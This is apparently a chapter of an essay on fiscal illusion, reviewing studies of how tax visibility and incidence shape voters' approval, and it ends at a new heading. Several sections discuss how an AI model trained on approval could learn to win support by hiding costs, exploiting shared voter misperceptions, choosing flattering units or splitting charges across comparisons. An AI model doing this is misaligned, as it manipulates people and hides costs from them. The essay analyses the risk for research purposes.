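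Drivers' behaviour may account for some of the rise in tolls. Traffic had never responded much to tolls (a 10% increase reduced it by about 0.5%), and it responded even less as electronic payment spread. An authority could then charge more without losing much traffic, whatever voters thought. The data also don't show how authorities spent the extra money, so drivers may have benefited from it.

One of Finkelstein's minor results is relevant to remedies. Some toll authorities automatically sent drivers a monthly statement, while others sent one only on request. She found no sign that tolls rose less where statements were automatic, but her estimates were too imprecise to rule out a large difference.

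### Withholding

A toll is a small part of most household budgets, and Finkelstein warns that the effect could differ for larger taxes. The obvious larger tax to consider is the income tax that employers withhold from wages. The economist Milton Friedman helped design American withholding during the Second World War and later regretted making it easier for government to grow. In 2005, some members of a presidential panel on tax reform refused to support a value-added tax, partly because nobody had good evidence on whether a less visible tax enlarges government.

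American states introduced withholding at different times, which should allow the same kind of before-and-after comparison as with the tolls. Libor Dušek tried this in a 2003 doctoral dissertation, but he noted that states seem to have introduced withholding when demand for bigger government was already growing. Withholding might therefore have caused any later tax increase or merely coincided with it. Withholding also makes income tax harder to evade, so it can raise more revenue even if taxpayers notice the tax as much as before.

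### Property tax paid with the mortgage

A cleaner test needs a tax whose visibility varies for reasons unrelated to local politics. Cabral and Hoxby found one in the American property tax. Most homeowners receive a large bill once or twice a year and write a cheque. But about half of homeowners with mortgages pay through escrow, where the lender collects the tax monthly with the mortgage and insurance payments, then pays the bill for them.

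Escrow uses all three devices drawn from Puviani. Even adding up the instalments is awkward, because they are based on last year's bill plus a cushion of up to a sixth, and the monthly total also changes with insurance premiums and interest rates. Nearly half of households with escrow pay automatically from their bank accounts.

Borrowers rarely decide whether to pay their property tax through escrow. Lenders don't mention escrow when they quote a mortgage, and many buyers learn of it only when they sign. It also doesn't affect what they pay for a house, because lenders count the property tax when deciding what a buyer can afford, whether or not it will be paid through escrow. Any effect of escrow on tax rates should therefore come through politics, whereas the rise in tolls could have come partly from drivers' behaviour.

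Comparing places with more and less escrow could still mislead. Lenders might insist on escrow where borrowers seem less settled, and those borrowers might also want less spending on local schools. Cabral and Hoxby therefore used an instrument, something that changes how common escrow is but should affect tax rates only through escrow. Some banks run national businesses that send out mortgage bills and chase late payments. These banks can add property tax to the bill at little cost, so they use escrow more. The researchers rated every bank by the size of this business relative to its mortgage lending, then averaged the ratings of the banks with branches in each county. They counted only banks that did at least half of their business outside the state, since such a bank would be unlikely to build a national billing operation to suit one county's taxes.

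They found that when the share of mortgage holders using escrow rose by 10 percentage points, the property tax rose by about 0.3% of a home's value, or $600 a year on a $200,000 house. This is a large effect, since the average tax in 2000 was 1.15% of a home's value. A one-standard-deviation increase in escrow use raised tax rates by about 1.2 standard deviations.

The abstract of the 2015 revision states the opposite, that more escrow produces "about a one standard deviation decrease in property tax rates". The results tables show that this is a mistake. All ten estimates that use the instrument with data for 2000 are positive, as are those for 1980 and 1990 and the simple correlations. One sentence in the section on voters' beliefs repeats the mistake, but the conclusion correctly states that visibility lowers tax rates, so escrow raises them.

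I'd trust the direction more than the size.

The estimate that uses the instrument is more than twelve times the one from an ordinary comparison with the same controls. Cabral and Hoxby attribute much of the gap to poor data, since the Census had filled in missing answers about escrow for 57% of households, sometimes using data from a different neighbourhood. In a few counties with official records, the ordinary estimate rose substantially but stayed below the one that uses the instrument. Controlling for income, house prices and other local characteristics hardly changes the instrument's result, which is reassuring.

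Voters seem to be part of how escrow affects tax rates. Many American states limit property taxes, often after a referendum, and states with more escrow had fewer limits. Ten percentage points more escrow made an overall cap on the tax rate 37 percentage points less likely. This comparison uses only state-level data, so it is much less precise than the one for tax rates.

Higher taxes might have bought better services. Cabral and Hoxby found no significant effect of escrow on pupils' reading or mathematics results, but their estimates are too imprecise to rule out a considerable improvement. People may also judge the visible tax too harshly. In both 1972 and 2005, about 38% of Americans called the property tax the worst tax, although surveys also found that people thought it gave them the best value for money. If a large annual bill provokes anger out of proportion to what the tax costs and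 buys, low rates in places without escrow could also differ from what informed voters would approve.

### Wrong about the bill, but right on average

Cabral and Hoxby tested whether escrow makes people underestimate their property tax by asking homeowners in nine Ohio counties what they had paid and comparing the answers with official records. Homeowners with escrow were much less accurate. Their errors had a standard deviation of $2,215, compared with $781 for those who paid the bill themselves.

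But they did not, on average, underestimate their taxes. Their answers were about $216 higher than those of similar homeowners who paid directly, a difference that could be due to chance. The margin of error allows for an average underestimate of at most about $80. Both political studies found higher taxes where people knew less about what they paid, but neither found that people underestimated their taxes.

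To explain this, Cabral and Hoxby adapt a model by the political scientist Arthur Lupia. A politician proposes a tax rate, and voters either accept it or keep the current one. Suppose the current rate is 1%, the median voter wants 0.9% and the politician wants 1.4%. If voters know their current rate, most of them will reject 1.4% or any other increase, because it would move the rate further from what they want.

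Voters who don't know their current tax rate can't tell whether a proposed rate of 1.4% is an increase or a cut. They vote on their general impression of the politician proposing it, perhaps from her speeches. The rate she proposes doesn't affect whether it passes, so she may as well propose the one she wants. When only some voters are informed, the result falls between this outcome and the one with fully informed voters, provided that the informed voters want much the same as everyone else. Ignorance therefore moves taxes towards the proposer's preferred rate even if voters' guesses are right on average, but it raises taxes only if the proposer wants a higher rate than the voters do.

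Finkelstein's formula for the perceived tax suggests another explanation. Suppose homeowners believe that they pay $2,000 plus a fifth of their actual tax. When the tax is $2,500, they are right. If the council raises it by $500, they notice only $100 of the increase. A survey taken before the increase would find no underestimation, yet the increase would meet little resistance. How much of a change people notice can matter more for winning their approval than whether they know the present amount. The Ohio survey covered a single year, so it can't show whether homeowners with escrow respond this way.

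### The ballot proposer and the optimizer

Like the politician in this model, a system trained on approval selects the proposals that voters judge. But the politician wants a particular tax rate and needs votes only to get it, while approval training rewards the votes themselves. When no voter knows the current rate, proposals of 0.9% and 1.4% win equal support. The politician therefore asks for 1.4%, but training would not push the system towards either rate, so it would go on proposing whatever it proposed at the start.

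That changes if developers also reward something that costs money. Suppose a model earns a bonus for each clinic that its proposals would fund. Raising a tax to pay for more clinics loses approval when voters keep track of that tax, and the loss offsets the bonus. If voters don't keep track of it, the model will propose raising it to fund more clinics, as a politician who wants a larger government would. Even a developer who added the bonus for good reasons would have given the model the preference that Cabral and Hoxby assume the politician has.

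Even without a bonus, a model can gain approval by exploiting the mistakes of voters who are right on average, but only if many voters make the same mistake at once. The Ohio errors concern each homeowner's own bill, and if they are independent of one another, the model can gain little from them. But if homeowners notice only a fifth of any increase, they all underestimate tax increases, and approval training would reward the model for putting increases into the escrow payment.

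## Voting on taxes whose burden is indirect

Homeowners who pay property tax through escrow may not know how much they pay, but they know they pay it. When the state collects a tax from sellers, a voter can be wrong about whether she bears any of it. Laboratory experiments are good at measuring this mistake because the experimenters set everyone's costs and payoffs, so they know whom the tax makes poorer.

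### How a tax on sellers reaches buyers

In a hypothetical market, four buyers each want two units of a good and value each unit at 140 points. Sellers have twelve units, which cost them between 85 and 110 points each to supply. The eighth-cheapest unit costs 100 and the ninth costs 105, so sellers sell eight units at a price between 100 and 105.

Now the state takes 25 points from the seller on every sale. At the old price a seller would keep 75 to 80 points, less than the cheapest unit costs, so nobody would sell. Buyers still want all eight units at any price up to 140, so they bid the price up until it covers the sellers' costs again, at 125 to 130. The sellers keep as much as before, and the buyers pay 25 points more. If the state had collected the 25 points from the buyers instead, the price would have stayed at 100 to 105, and the buyers would still have spent 125 to 130 in total.

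Buyers bear the whole tax here because they want the same amount at the higher price. If they could easily go without, sellers would bear part of it. In France, for example, one study of sales taxes estimated that buyers bore 57% of the tax on new cars and 77% of the tax on housing repairs. As long as prices can adjust freely, the split is the same whichever side pays the tax to the government. If prices are rigid, the split does depend on which side is billed, so a voter who would rather tax sellers isn't always mistaken.

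### A losing proposal that voters accepted

*Testing the Mill hypothesis of fiscal illusion* (Sausgruber and Tyran, 2004) ran this market with 80 students in Innsbruck, divided into 20 groups of four buyers. Computers played the two sellers, so nobody could vote out of sympathy or resentment towards them. After 15 rounds of trading, each group voted on whether to introduce the 25-point tax and share the revenue equally among the six traders, with two yes votes enough to pass it. Ten groups voted on a tax collected from buyers and ten on a tax collected from sellers.

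Either way, the proposal would cost the voters money. Eight sales at 25 points each raise 200 points, so each trader receives about 33. But each buyer bears 50 points of tax on two units, a net loss of about 17 points a round from an income of 70 to 80. The points the buyers lose go to the computerized sellers, who receive a share of the revenue but bear none of the tax.

The voters knew all the costs and values in the market and had twelve minutes to study the proposal. Before voting, they had to correctly calculate their own tax payment and their share of the revenue. Sausgruber and Tyran paid them for accurate forecasts of prices and quantities, and used these to calculate how much each voter expected to gain or lose. The groups voted three times, with 15 rounds of trading after each vote. For the third vote, they switched to the tax they hadn't yet voted on.

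| | Tax on sellers | Tax on buyers |
|---|---|---|
| Groups accepting, first vote | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Groups accepting, second vote | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Groups accepting, third vote (after the switch) | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Average expected change in income, first vote | +10.3 | −9.9 |
| Average expected change in income, second vote | −2.1 | −20.5 |
| Average expected change in income, third vote | −4.2 | −19.8 |
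| Change in income predicted by theory | −16.7 | −16.7 |

Actual losses matched the theory almost exactly and did not differ between the two taxes, so the difference in the first vote came from how voters perceived the taxes. Of those voting on the seller tax, 72% underestimated the price rise and 30% expected none of the tax to be passed on to them.

These forecasts imply an attention weight w, the share of the 50-point burden that a buyer notices. She expects her income to change by 33.3 − 50w points. Assuming that voters expected the usual eight sales, the average forecasts in the first vote correspond to a weight of about 0.46 for the seller tax and 0.86 for the buyer tax. A buyer expects to gain from the proposal if her weight is below two thirds, so she could expect half of the burden and still vote for it.

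The swing from one group in ten to nine in ten exaggerates the change in individual opinion. Of the individual voters, 63% voted for the seller tax and 28% for the buyer tax. Because a tax needed only two yes votes out of four to pass, this gap of 35 percentage points became a gap of 80 points between groups. If three yes votes had been required and people had voted independently at the same rates, the seller tax would have passed in only about half the groups.

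### How quickly the laboratory voters learned

Most groups that accepted the seller tax then lost money for 15 rounds, and in the second vote only five of the ten accepted it again. Sausgruber and Tyran conclude that the illusion no longer had a significant effect on which proposals passed, although it persisted in individual forecasts. But the gap was still considerable, at five acceptances against two, and with ten groups on each side the test could easily have missed a real effect.

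The groups that had begun with the buyer tax also learned from it, although nearly all of them had rejected it and so never paid it. Only three of these ten groups then accepted the seller tax, compared with nine of the ten inexperienced groups. Considering the more visible tax first seems to have helped them judge the less visible one. Even so, they expected to lose only 4 points a round, about a quarter of the true loss.

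Sausgruber and Tyran acknowledge that their design made learning easy. The market was simple, nothing else changed, and each buyer saw her profit after every round.

### Choosing the dearer tax

In their later study, *Tax Salience, Voting, and Deliberation*, Sausgruber and Tyran (2009) removed the redistribution and asked voters to choose between two taxes. They told groups of five buyers that the market had to be taxed and that nobody would get the revenue back. The default was a 25-point tax on buyers. Each voter named the highest tax on sellers, from 0 to 50 points, that she would accept to avoid the buyer tax. A computer then drew a number between 25 and 50. If the number was no higher than the group's median answer, the seller tax applied at that rate. Otherwise, the buyer tax applied. A voter's answer could affect whether the seller tax applied but not its rate, so she had no reason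 to misstate her preference.

A voter who understood the market would name a tax of 25 or less, because a higher tax would leave her poorer no matter who handed it over to the government. But 57% of voters named more than 25, and so did the median voter in 10 of 15 groups.

Some of these voters may have been confused. To check, Sausgruber and Tyran reversed the taxes for 14 other groups, so that the default was a 25-point seller tax and voters named the highest buyer tax they would accept in its place. Only 24% named more than 25, and one group had a median above 25. Confusion alone would have produced similar results in both versions, so the difference of 33 percentage points is a better measure of the bias than the 57%.

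Another 12 groups had five minutes to discuss the taxes in a written chat before each vote. About 90% of the messages before the first vote were about the proposal, and every group saw at least one correct and at least one incorrect argument. One participant wrote, "I propose to choose a high tax since we are the buyers." Two thirds of these groups still had a median above 25, the same share as among the groups without discussion.

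Discussion did make people within a group agree more. The spread of votes within a group roughly halved, while the spread between groups doubled, so some groups settled firmly on the right answer and others firmly on the wrong one. Much depended on who was in the group. Among participants who didn't argue consistently for either side, 18 of 20 voted for the more expensive tax when nobody in their group argued consistently against it. When somebody did, 6 of 13 voted for it.

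Losing money changed people's votes more. Over five votes, people who had paid a tax above 25 became 38 percentage points less likely to vote for one again, while repeating the vote alone had no clear effect. Discussion also began to help once groups had lost money by paying the more expensive tax, and their median then moved in the right direction in 31 of 33 cases. Even so, about 40% of individuals still named more than 25 in the fifth vote, with or without discussion.

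The first votes are probably the closest comparison to approval training, because a developer who asks people to choose between two tax proposals usually gets their answer before anyone has lived under either one. Each new proposal may also present the burden in an unfamiliar way, although the students' improvement after switching taxes suggests that some learning would carry over.

### Overlooking the money that comes back

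Voters can also fail to notice a benefit. In *Policy Blind Spots*, Vora put each participant in a market with 1,000 computerized buyers and asked whether to accept a tax whose revenue would be shared equally among everyone, or a subsidy that everyone would fund equally. In some rounds, participants were asked about repealing such a measure. They could see everybody's demand for the good, and the computer made the most profitable purchases for them, so they only had to work out whether the measure would make them richer.

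Participants chose the losing option 26% of the time. They were wrong about 40% of the time when the shared payment or levy affected their income more than the price change did, compared with 21% in the other rounds. Vora estimated from the values they put on their choices that they counted the price change almost fully but only about 41% of the direct effect of the shared payment or levy.

Vora's participants and the Innsbruck voters both underweighted the part of the policy's effect that depended on what others would do, although their mistakes seem opposite. The Innsbruck voters had to calculate their refund before voting and then infer how the market price would respond. They counted the refund and missed the price rise. Vora's participants could see the price change but had to infer the refund from the purchases of 1,000 other buyers. Vora's pattern makes voters too pessimistic about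 a tax with a refund. It makes them too optimistic about a subsidy because they overlook the levy that pays for it.

A system trained on approval could exploit this second pattern by proposing subsidies funded by small charges on everybody. But it could also win votes by making a worthwhile tax easier to understand. Vora tested this in a national survey in the United States in 2023, using a carbon tax that returns its revenue equally to everyone. Suppose the tax is $50 a tonne and the average person emits 10 tonnes. Somebody who emits 8 tonnes pays $400 and receives $500, gaining $100. The redesigned version charges $50 only for each tonne above the average and pays $50 for each tonne below it, so the same person just receives $100.

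The two versions have the same financial effect on everyone, yet 48% of respondents supported the original and 83% supported the redesign. Adding sentences that explained the original raised its support by at most 3 percentage points. The gap was largest among people who had overlooked shared payments in separate test questions, which suggests that the redesign corrected a mistake.

The redesign may not have corrected every mistake, however. According to studies that Vora cites, between 56% and 70% of American households would gain financially from such a tax, but support for the redesign was higher, at 83%. Some supporters who would lose money may have accepted the loss for the sake of the climate, while others may have wrongly assumed that they emit less than average. Making the reward prominent could encourage that assumption.

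### Overlooking how people will adjust

A voter can know every payment in a proposal and still misjudge it if she assumes that people won't change their behavior in response. Dal Bó, Dal Bó and Eyster (2018) argue in *The demand for bad policy when voters underappreciate equilibrium effects* that this mistake makes voters partly responsible for bad policies, which economists usually blame on politicians or institutions.

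Suppose two people fish the same lake. If both fish lightly, each earns £9, and if both fish heavily, each earns £5. If only one fishes heavily, that person earns £11 and the other earns £3. Each does better by fishing heavily whatever the other does, so both fish heavily and earn £5. A £3 tax on heavy fishing would make light fishing the better choice, earning £9 rather than £8 if the other person fished lightly, and £3 rather than £2 if the other fished heavily. Both would switch to light fishing, earn £9 and pay no tax. But a voter who assumes that both will keep fishing heavily expects the tax to cut her earnings from £5 to £2, so she votes no.

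In Vora's experiment, this mistake mattered less than overlooking the shared payments. Participants undervalued the benefit of adjusting their own purchases by about 22%, though this estimate is imprecise. The mistake may matter more when a policy's main purpose is to change behaviour. In *A Remedy to the Demand for Bad Policy*, Ghidoni, Immordino and Roberti (2026) offered participants a tax that would have made them better off by changing what people did, and only 27.5% voted for it. A redesigned reform won 70% of the vote. Its additional incentives applied to behaviour that people would not choose once the reform was in force, so they appealed to voters who had not predicted that people would adjust.

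The redesign worked by accommodating the voters' mistake, and the voters benefited. A system trained to win approval could learn the same technique and use it for good and bad reforms alike. For example, it might promise compensation that looks generous to people who expect behaviour to stay the same, but that hardly anyone would qualify for once behaviour changed. If voters approved of the measure only because of this promise, fewer would have voted for it had they understood who would qualify.

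### Judging each tax alone

McCaffery and Baron, in *Thinking About Tax*, attribute many such mistakes to what they call an isolation effect, in which people concentrate on the most noticeable part of a problem and neglect relevant information that isn't in front of them. In online experiments, McCaffery and Baron asked the same people about equivalent taxes in different forms and looked for contradictions, so they did not have to decide which tax was best. They report that people preferred hidden taxes to transparent ones. Like Puviani, they think a tax meets less opposition when nobody is sure who bears it, and they give taxes on company profits as an example.

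Isolation also affects how people combine taxes. Suppose a voter wants poorer households to pay 10% of their income in total and richer ones 30%, and an existing flat tax already takes 10% from everyone. A second tax should then take nothing from poorer households and 20% from richer ones. If she considers the second tax alone, she might choose 5% and 15% because that looks reasonably progressive. The totals would then be 15% and 25% instead of the 10% and 30% she wanted.

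*Masking Redistribution (or its Absence)* (Baron and McCaffery, 2004) describes an experiment in which people made this kind of mistake. Participants ranked whole tax systems and put a moderately progressive one first, a steeply progressive one second and a flat one last. The researchers then used a flat tax to raise half of the revenue and adjusted the remaining tax so that the totals stayed the same. Participants now ranked the steeply progressive system last, apparently because its remaining tax had to include payments to the poorest households and so looked extreme by itself.

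People who compare policy proposals to train a language model may be in the same position, because each comparison usually concerns a single request. A model could win approval for a health charge, a transport charge and an energy charge in separate comparisons that never show the total, even if the same people would reject the three together.

People's views of a fair tax can depend on whether it is stated in percentages or dollars. McCaffery and Baron asked people what a fair tax would be for households with different incomes. For households earning $200,000, people chose an average of 24.6% when they answered in percentages, but the equivalent of 16.8% when they answered in dollars. For households earning $25,000, the units made almost no difference. A flat tax stated in dollars already looks progressive, since richer people pay more dollars. A model trained to win approval for a particular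 tax schedule could therefore present it in whichever units made it more appealing, without stating any incorrect numbers.

Explaining how tax deductions work helped only a little in Baron and McCaffery's experiments. Deductions save more for people who pay higher tax rates, so they help the rich more than the poor. After reading an explanation of this, people who understood it and thought the rich should pay more became less favourable to deductions, but only by about a third of a point on a nine-point scale. Even after the explanation, 28% of the answers to a question testing it were wrong.

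### Real taxpayers and survey respondents

The Swedes who called the payroll tax a tax on employers show that such misunderstandings exist outside the laboratory. Sausgruber and Tyran cite a similar survey, published in 2001, which asked people what fraction of their gross pay went to public pensions and reminded them to include their employer's contributions. In France, 52% underestimated the fraction and 4% overestimated it. The shares were 45% and 13% in Germany, and 68% and 5% in Spain. But these surveys don't show how many people would vote differently if they knew the correct figure.

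Zacher (2024), in *What Forms of Redistribution Do Americans Want?*, surveyed 1,201 Americans in late 2022 and early 2023, deliberately including many with high incomes. Respondents rated public benefits (such as school funding and health care) and tax increases, both separately and in combination. Support for the same benefit varied by 17 to 23 percentage points depending on the tax attached to it. Most respondents supported a wide range of benefits if the tax fell on incomes above $1 million, but no combination won a majority if everybody's taxes rose. According to Dolan (2025), in *Americans support economic redistribution when the wealthy pay*, support for public pre-kindergarten classes was nearly 30 points lower when the proposal raised taxes at all income levels than when the question mentioned no cost.

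Not all of these differences are fiscal illusion. Someone who wants millionaires to pay for schools but doesn't want to pay for them herself may understand both proposals perfectly. Zacher also uses "hidden cost" to mean a cost left out of the question, which is different from a tax included in prices. The comparison with unmentioned costs still matters for language models, because if leaving out the cost can raise approval by nearly 30 points, then training a model on approval strongly rewards leaving it out.

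Tariffs present voters with the same problem as the seller tax in Innsbruck. Customs officials collect them from importing firms, and the burden then falls on some mix of foreign exporters, importers and shoppers. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated in February 2026 that American firms and consumers had borne nearly 90% of the cost of the tariffs the United States imposed in 2025. The estimate groups firms with consumers, so it doesn't show how much of the cost reached shop prices.

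The visibility of these tariffs also became a political dispute. In April 2025, Punchbowl News reported that Amazon planned to show shoppers how much tariffs added to its prices, and the White House press secretary called the plan "a hostile and political act". Amazon said the team running its low-cost Haul store had considered the idea but the company had never approved it. Such labels would resemble the supermarket tags that showed sales tax in California, except that shoppers might also remember the figures when they voted.

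### How long the mistake lasts outside the laboratory

The students in Innsbruck could compare their income with and without a tax within a couple of hours, in an otherwise unchanged market. An employee never sees the wage she would have earned without a payroll tax, and a shopper can't easily separate a tariff's effect on prices from everything else that changes them. Both may therefore pay for years without the kind of experience that corrected the students' mistakes. Many of the French, German and Spanish respondents underestimated their pension contributions even though the pension systems were long established. Mistakes about who bears a tax probably fade much more slowly in real life than in the experiments, and some may not fade at all.

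Political campaigns could speed up the correction, since opponents of a tax have good reason to tell voters who will bear it. The Innsbruck chats suggest this won't always work, because supporters can be just as persuasive and voters may have no experience of their own to check the arguments against.

The effect on real votes is harder to judge. In both laboratory studies, changing who handed over the money shifted the first vote by about a third of the voters. The same change would probably shift a real electorate less, because many people vote by party or care more about what the money buys. We can't estimate the size of the effect from Zacher's differences, because they combine mistakes with genuine preferences about who should pay.

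A much smaller but consistent effect could still matter in training. If a less visible tax beat an equivalent visible one by 53% to 47%, and a model began by proposing the two equally often, Shapira and colleagues' formula implies that the model would come to propose the less visible tax 62% of the time at a training pressure of k = 4 and 92% at k = 20.

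## Transfers that voters misjudge and costs that come later

Voters can overlook a benefit as easily as a tax. A government that wants to give a homeowner $2,000 can send her a cheque or let her deduct enough mortgage interest to cut her tax by $2,000. Both cost the government the same and leave her equally well off, but she may think of only the cheque as a government benefit.

Mettler and Koch (2012), in *Who Says They Have Ever Used A Government Social Program?*, analysed a 2008 survey of 1,000 randomly chosen Americans, plus an extra 200 young people and 200 people on low incomes. Interviewers first asked whether respondents had ever used a "government social program", and 57% said no. They then asked about 21 federal programmes one at a time, including public pensions, student loans and tax breaks for mortgages and childcare. About 95% of the people who had said no had used at least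 one, and on average these people had used 3.8.

The answers depended heavily on how people received the benefit. Of those who had claimed the mortgage interest deduction, 60% said they had never used a government social programme, compared with 25% of those who had received food stamps. Income probably doesn't fully explain the difference. The earned income tax credit goes to low-paid workers, yet 47% of its recipients said they had never used a programme, according to Mettler's table in Good Authority's *The invisible American welfare state* (2011).

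Some of this denial may come from the wording of the question. A homeowner may know that the government gives her a tax break and still not call it a "social program". Among people who had used the same programmes, the estimated chance of saying yes rose from 31% for the most conservative to 54% for the most liberal. SoRelle and Shanks (2024), in *The policy acknowledgement gap*, discuss motivated reasoning and the wish to give a respectable answer as rival explanations. Mettler and Koch tried to isolate the effect of programme design statistically, but their method assumes that income affects the answer only through the programmes people use, and richer people may have other reasons for saying no.

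The survey also doesn't show that people undervalue the money. A homeowner who never thinks of her deduction as government help might still vote against anyone who proposed abolishing it. Taxpayers without mortgages may not notice that they help pay for it. The economist Eugene Steuerle, whom Mettler and Koch quote, said of a tax break and an equivalent spending programme, "One looks like smaller government; one looks like bigger government." A tax break can therefore hide a benefit from the people who receive it and a cost from everyone else, and its effect on approval depends on which matters more.

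### A tax cut in the pay packet

In 2008, the United States government sent most households a one-off payment to stimulate the economy. In 2009, it used a tax credit called Making Work Pay, worth up to $400 a worker, and delivered most of it by having employers withhold less tax. A worker who got the full amount over a year took home about $8 more a week.

In a *New York Times* and CBS News poll in September 2010, fewer than one in ten respondents knew that the Obama administration had lowered taxes for most Americans, and about a third thought their taxes had gone up. Some may have been thinking of state taxes or answering out of party loyalty, but a tax cut that raises weekly pay by $8 is also easy to miss.

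In *Check in the Mail or More in the Paycheck?*, Sahm, Shapiro and Slemrod (2010) compared survey responses to a one-off payment and a reduction in tax withholding. About 25% of households said the payment led them mostly to increase their spending, against 13% for the reduced withholding. Officials had hoped that people would spend the small rise in pay from reduced withholding without thinking about it. The recession was deeper in 2009, when withholding was reduced, which may account for some of the difference.

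Puviani's point about instalments seems to apply to benefits too, since a government gets less credit for a benefit it pays out in small amounts. A designer who cared only about approval would therefore collect taxes weekly and pay benefits once a year.

### A carbon rebate that voters expected to lose from

Most people can gain from a carbon tax that returns its revenue equally, like the one in Vora's survey, because richer households burn more fuel and pay more of the tax. The French government instead kept most of the revenue from its rising carbon tax, and froze the rate in late 2018 after the "yellow vest" protests.

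Douenne and Fabre (2020), in *Yellow Vests, Carbon Tax Aversion, and Biased Beliefs*, surveyed 3,002 people in France a few months later. They described a proposal to add a tax of €50 per tonne of carbon dioxide, which would raise the price of petrol by 11 cents a litre, and to pay every adult €110 a year. Using official data on household spending, they estimated that 70% of households would gain. Only 14% of respondents expected to gain, and another 22% expected no change. The estimated average gain was €24 a year per "consumption unit", a measure of household size that counts additional members as less than a full adult. Respondents expected an average loss of €89. Only 10% approved of the proposal.

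This pessimism didn't come from assuming that drivers can't cut back. On average, respondents estimated fairly accurately how much people would reduce their fuel use, and even if nobody had cut back, 77% of respondents would still have underestimated their gain.

Douenne and Fabre then told many respondents whether a household like theirs would probably gain or lose, based on what they had said about their home, heating and driving, and said that such estimates were right five times in six. Among people who wrongly expected to lose and were told that they would probably gain, only 12% believed it afterwards. Respondents gave more weight to the estimate when it showed a loss, and supporters of the protests were especially likely to dismiss an estimate that showed a gain.

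The working paper attributes this to motivated reasoning, in which people who dislike a tax adjust their beliefs to justify the dislike. The published version, *Yellow vests, pessimistic beliefs, and carbon tax aversion* (2022), also allows for distrust and uncertainty as explanations. Distrust would be understandable, since a driver might accept the arithmetic and still expect a later government to keep the tax but drop the payment.

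In a later summary, Douenne and Fabre report that people who did become convinced they would gain became 50 percentage points more likely to accept the tax, counting any answer other than no as acceptance. Being convinced that the tax would reduce emissions added 40 points. To separate the effect of expecting to gain from the effect of having a lower income, the researchers also proposed versions that paid only the poorest 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of adults, and compared people with similar incomes who saw different versions. Someone at the 35th percentile of income, for example, was equally likely to see the 30% version, which would pay her nothing, or the 40% version, which would pay her.

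The working paper estimates that 90% of people would approve if they had correct beliefs about the effects on their own finances, poorer households and emissions. That figure is a long extrapolation from the data, because the researchers managed to correct few of these beliefs.

The 12% may matter more than the 90% for approval training, because a model that proposed the rebate and explained it honestly would win over few of the people it would benefit. Training would therefore strongly discourage proposing the rebate and do little to encourage explaining it honestly. The model might propose other climate measures instead. The same French respondents strongly supported public investment, and preferred regulations and subsidies to taxes. Douenne and Fabre suggest that people favour the policies whose costs they notice least, even when those policies cost more for the same result. But they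 also point out that better public transport gives drivers an alternative to paying for fuel.

### Rebates that people had already received

The French survey concerned a proposal, and people might have become less pessimistic once the money arrived. For years, only Canada and Switzerland paid such rebates, and most people in both countries received them without learning how much they were getting.

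In April 2019, Canada's federal government began charging C$20 per tonne of carbon dioxide in provinces that had no adequate carbon price of their own. It gave the money back through a credit on the annual tax return, and about 80% of households got back more than they paid. Political scientists surveyed residents of five provinces up to five times between February 2019 and May 2020, starting with 3,313 people. They asked about the rebate in July 2019, soon after most households had first received it.

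| | Ontario | Saskatchewan |
|---|---|---|
| Knew they had received a rebate | 55% | 75% |
| Average guess at its size | C$149 | C$268 |
| True average | C$217 | C$444 |
| Average guess among those who knew | C$198 | C$315 |

In Ontario, most of the shortfall came from people who did not know they had received anything. Support for carbon pricing changed little. By May 2020, it was within two percentage points of its starting level in Ontario and had risen five points, to 32%, in Saskatchewan.

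In late 2019, the researchers showed a random half of 605 respondents in these two provinces a mock-up of their own tax return with the rebate highlighted. People who saw it raised their estimates of the rebate but became less likely to think it covered what the tax cost them, so their estimates of the cost must have risen even more. Their support for the tax did not change. The mock-up may have reminded them that they were paying the tax, or the true rebate may have seemed small compared with the costs they had heard about from the tax's opponents. The effect was concentrated among Conservative voters.

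Swiss residents had been receiving a rebate for over ten years as a discount on their health insurance. When the same researchers surveyed 1,050 of them in December 2019, 85% did not know about the discount, which was worth 5.35 francs a month. The researchers asked half of the respondents to fetch their insurance form, then showed them where the rebate appeared. This raised support for the existing tax by about a fifth of a standard deviation, but did not raise support for increasing it, even by 3 centimes a litre of heating oil.

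Canada later made its rebate easier to notice. From 2022, the government paid it every three months instead of through the tax return, and in 2024 it renamed the "Climate Action Incentive Payment" the "Canada Carbon Rebate". By then the charge had reached C$80 a tonne and the Conservative opposition was campaigning to "axe the tax". Mark Carney became prime minister in March 2025. Although his party had introduced the charge, he cut it to zero from 1 April, and the last regular rebates went out that month.

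Carney kept a separate carbon price for large industrial emitters, whose costs reach households only through the prices of other goods. A theory of fiscal illusion would predict that a government would drop the visible charge and keep the hidden one. There was also a good environmental argument for this choice, since analysts expected the industrial price to cut emissions by more. Canada's experience at least suggests that regular payments to most households are not enough to protect a tax that drivers see advertised at petrol stations.

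### Pension promises

A government can also provide a benefit now and delay the cost until after the vote. An American town that raises its teachers' wages has to pay for the raise this year, but if it promises them larger pensions, much of the cost may come decades later. Even specialists disagree about how large that cost will be, because it depends on how much the pension fund's investments earn.

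*Shrouded Costs of Government* (Glaeser and Ponzetto, 2014) models two politicians who compete for votes by promising wages and pensions to public employees. A promise can affect only the votes of people who hear about it. Taxpayers hear about promises from the news, while employees hear about them from the news and their union. Both sources convey wage promises better than pension promises.

Suppose half of all voters learn about a wage promise from the news, and half of employees independently learn about it from their union. Then 50% of taxpayers and 75% of employees know about it, so employees are 1.5 times as likely to know as taxpayers. If each source is only a fifth as likely to inform people of a pension promise, 10% of taxpayers and 19% of employees know about that, so employees are 1.9 times as likely to know. A dollar of pension therefore wins more support from employees than a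 dollar of wages does for each taxpayer's vote that a politician risks, so both politicians shift pay towards pensions.

In the model, employees would also be better off with higher wages and smaller pensions at the same total cost, because they can't borrow against a pension while young. Glaeser and Ponzetto cite a study of Illinois teachers who turned down the chance to buy extra pension rights worth much more than the price.

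In Glaeser and Ponzetto's model, voters who don't hear politicians' pension promises still infer them correctly on average, but they can't reward a politician who promises less, because they wouldn't hear about that either. Voters who allow for the costs an AI system usually hides have the same problem, because they can't reward it for a proposal that really is cheaper. Glaeser and Ponzetto say their main political results would also hold if uninformed voters underestimated pension costs, which is perhaps more realistic.

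In the model, pensions fall when employees have to help fund them out of current pay, because employees then ask for smaller pensions. State control pushes pensions down because state news media cover them more than local media do, but it also pushes them up because more public employees can vote in a state election than in the town where they work. Glaeser and Ponzetto compared Massachusetts and Ohio, which control local pensions centrally, with California and Pennsylvania, which leave more to localities. Central control seems to have made pensions modestly less generous, mainly because employees contribute more, though Glaeser and Ponzetto are wary of drawing strong conclusions from four states.

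### Disaster relief and preparedness

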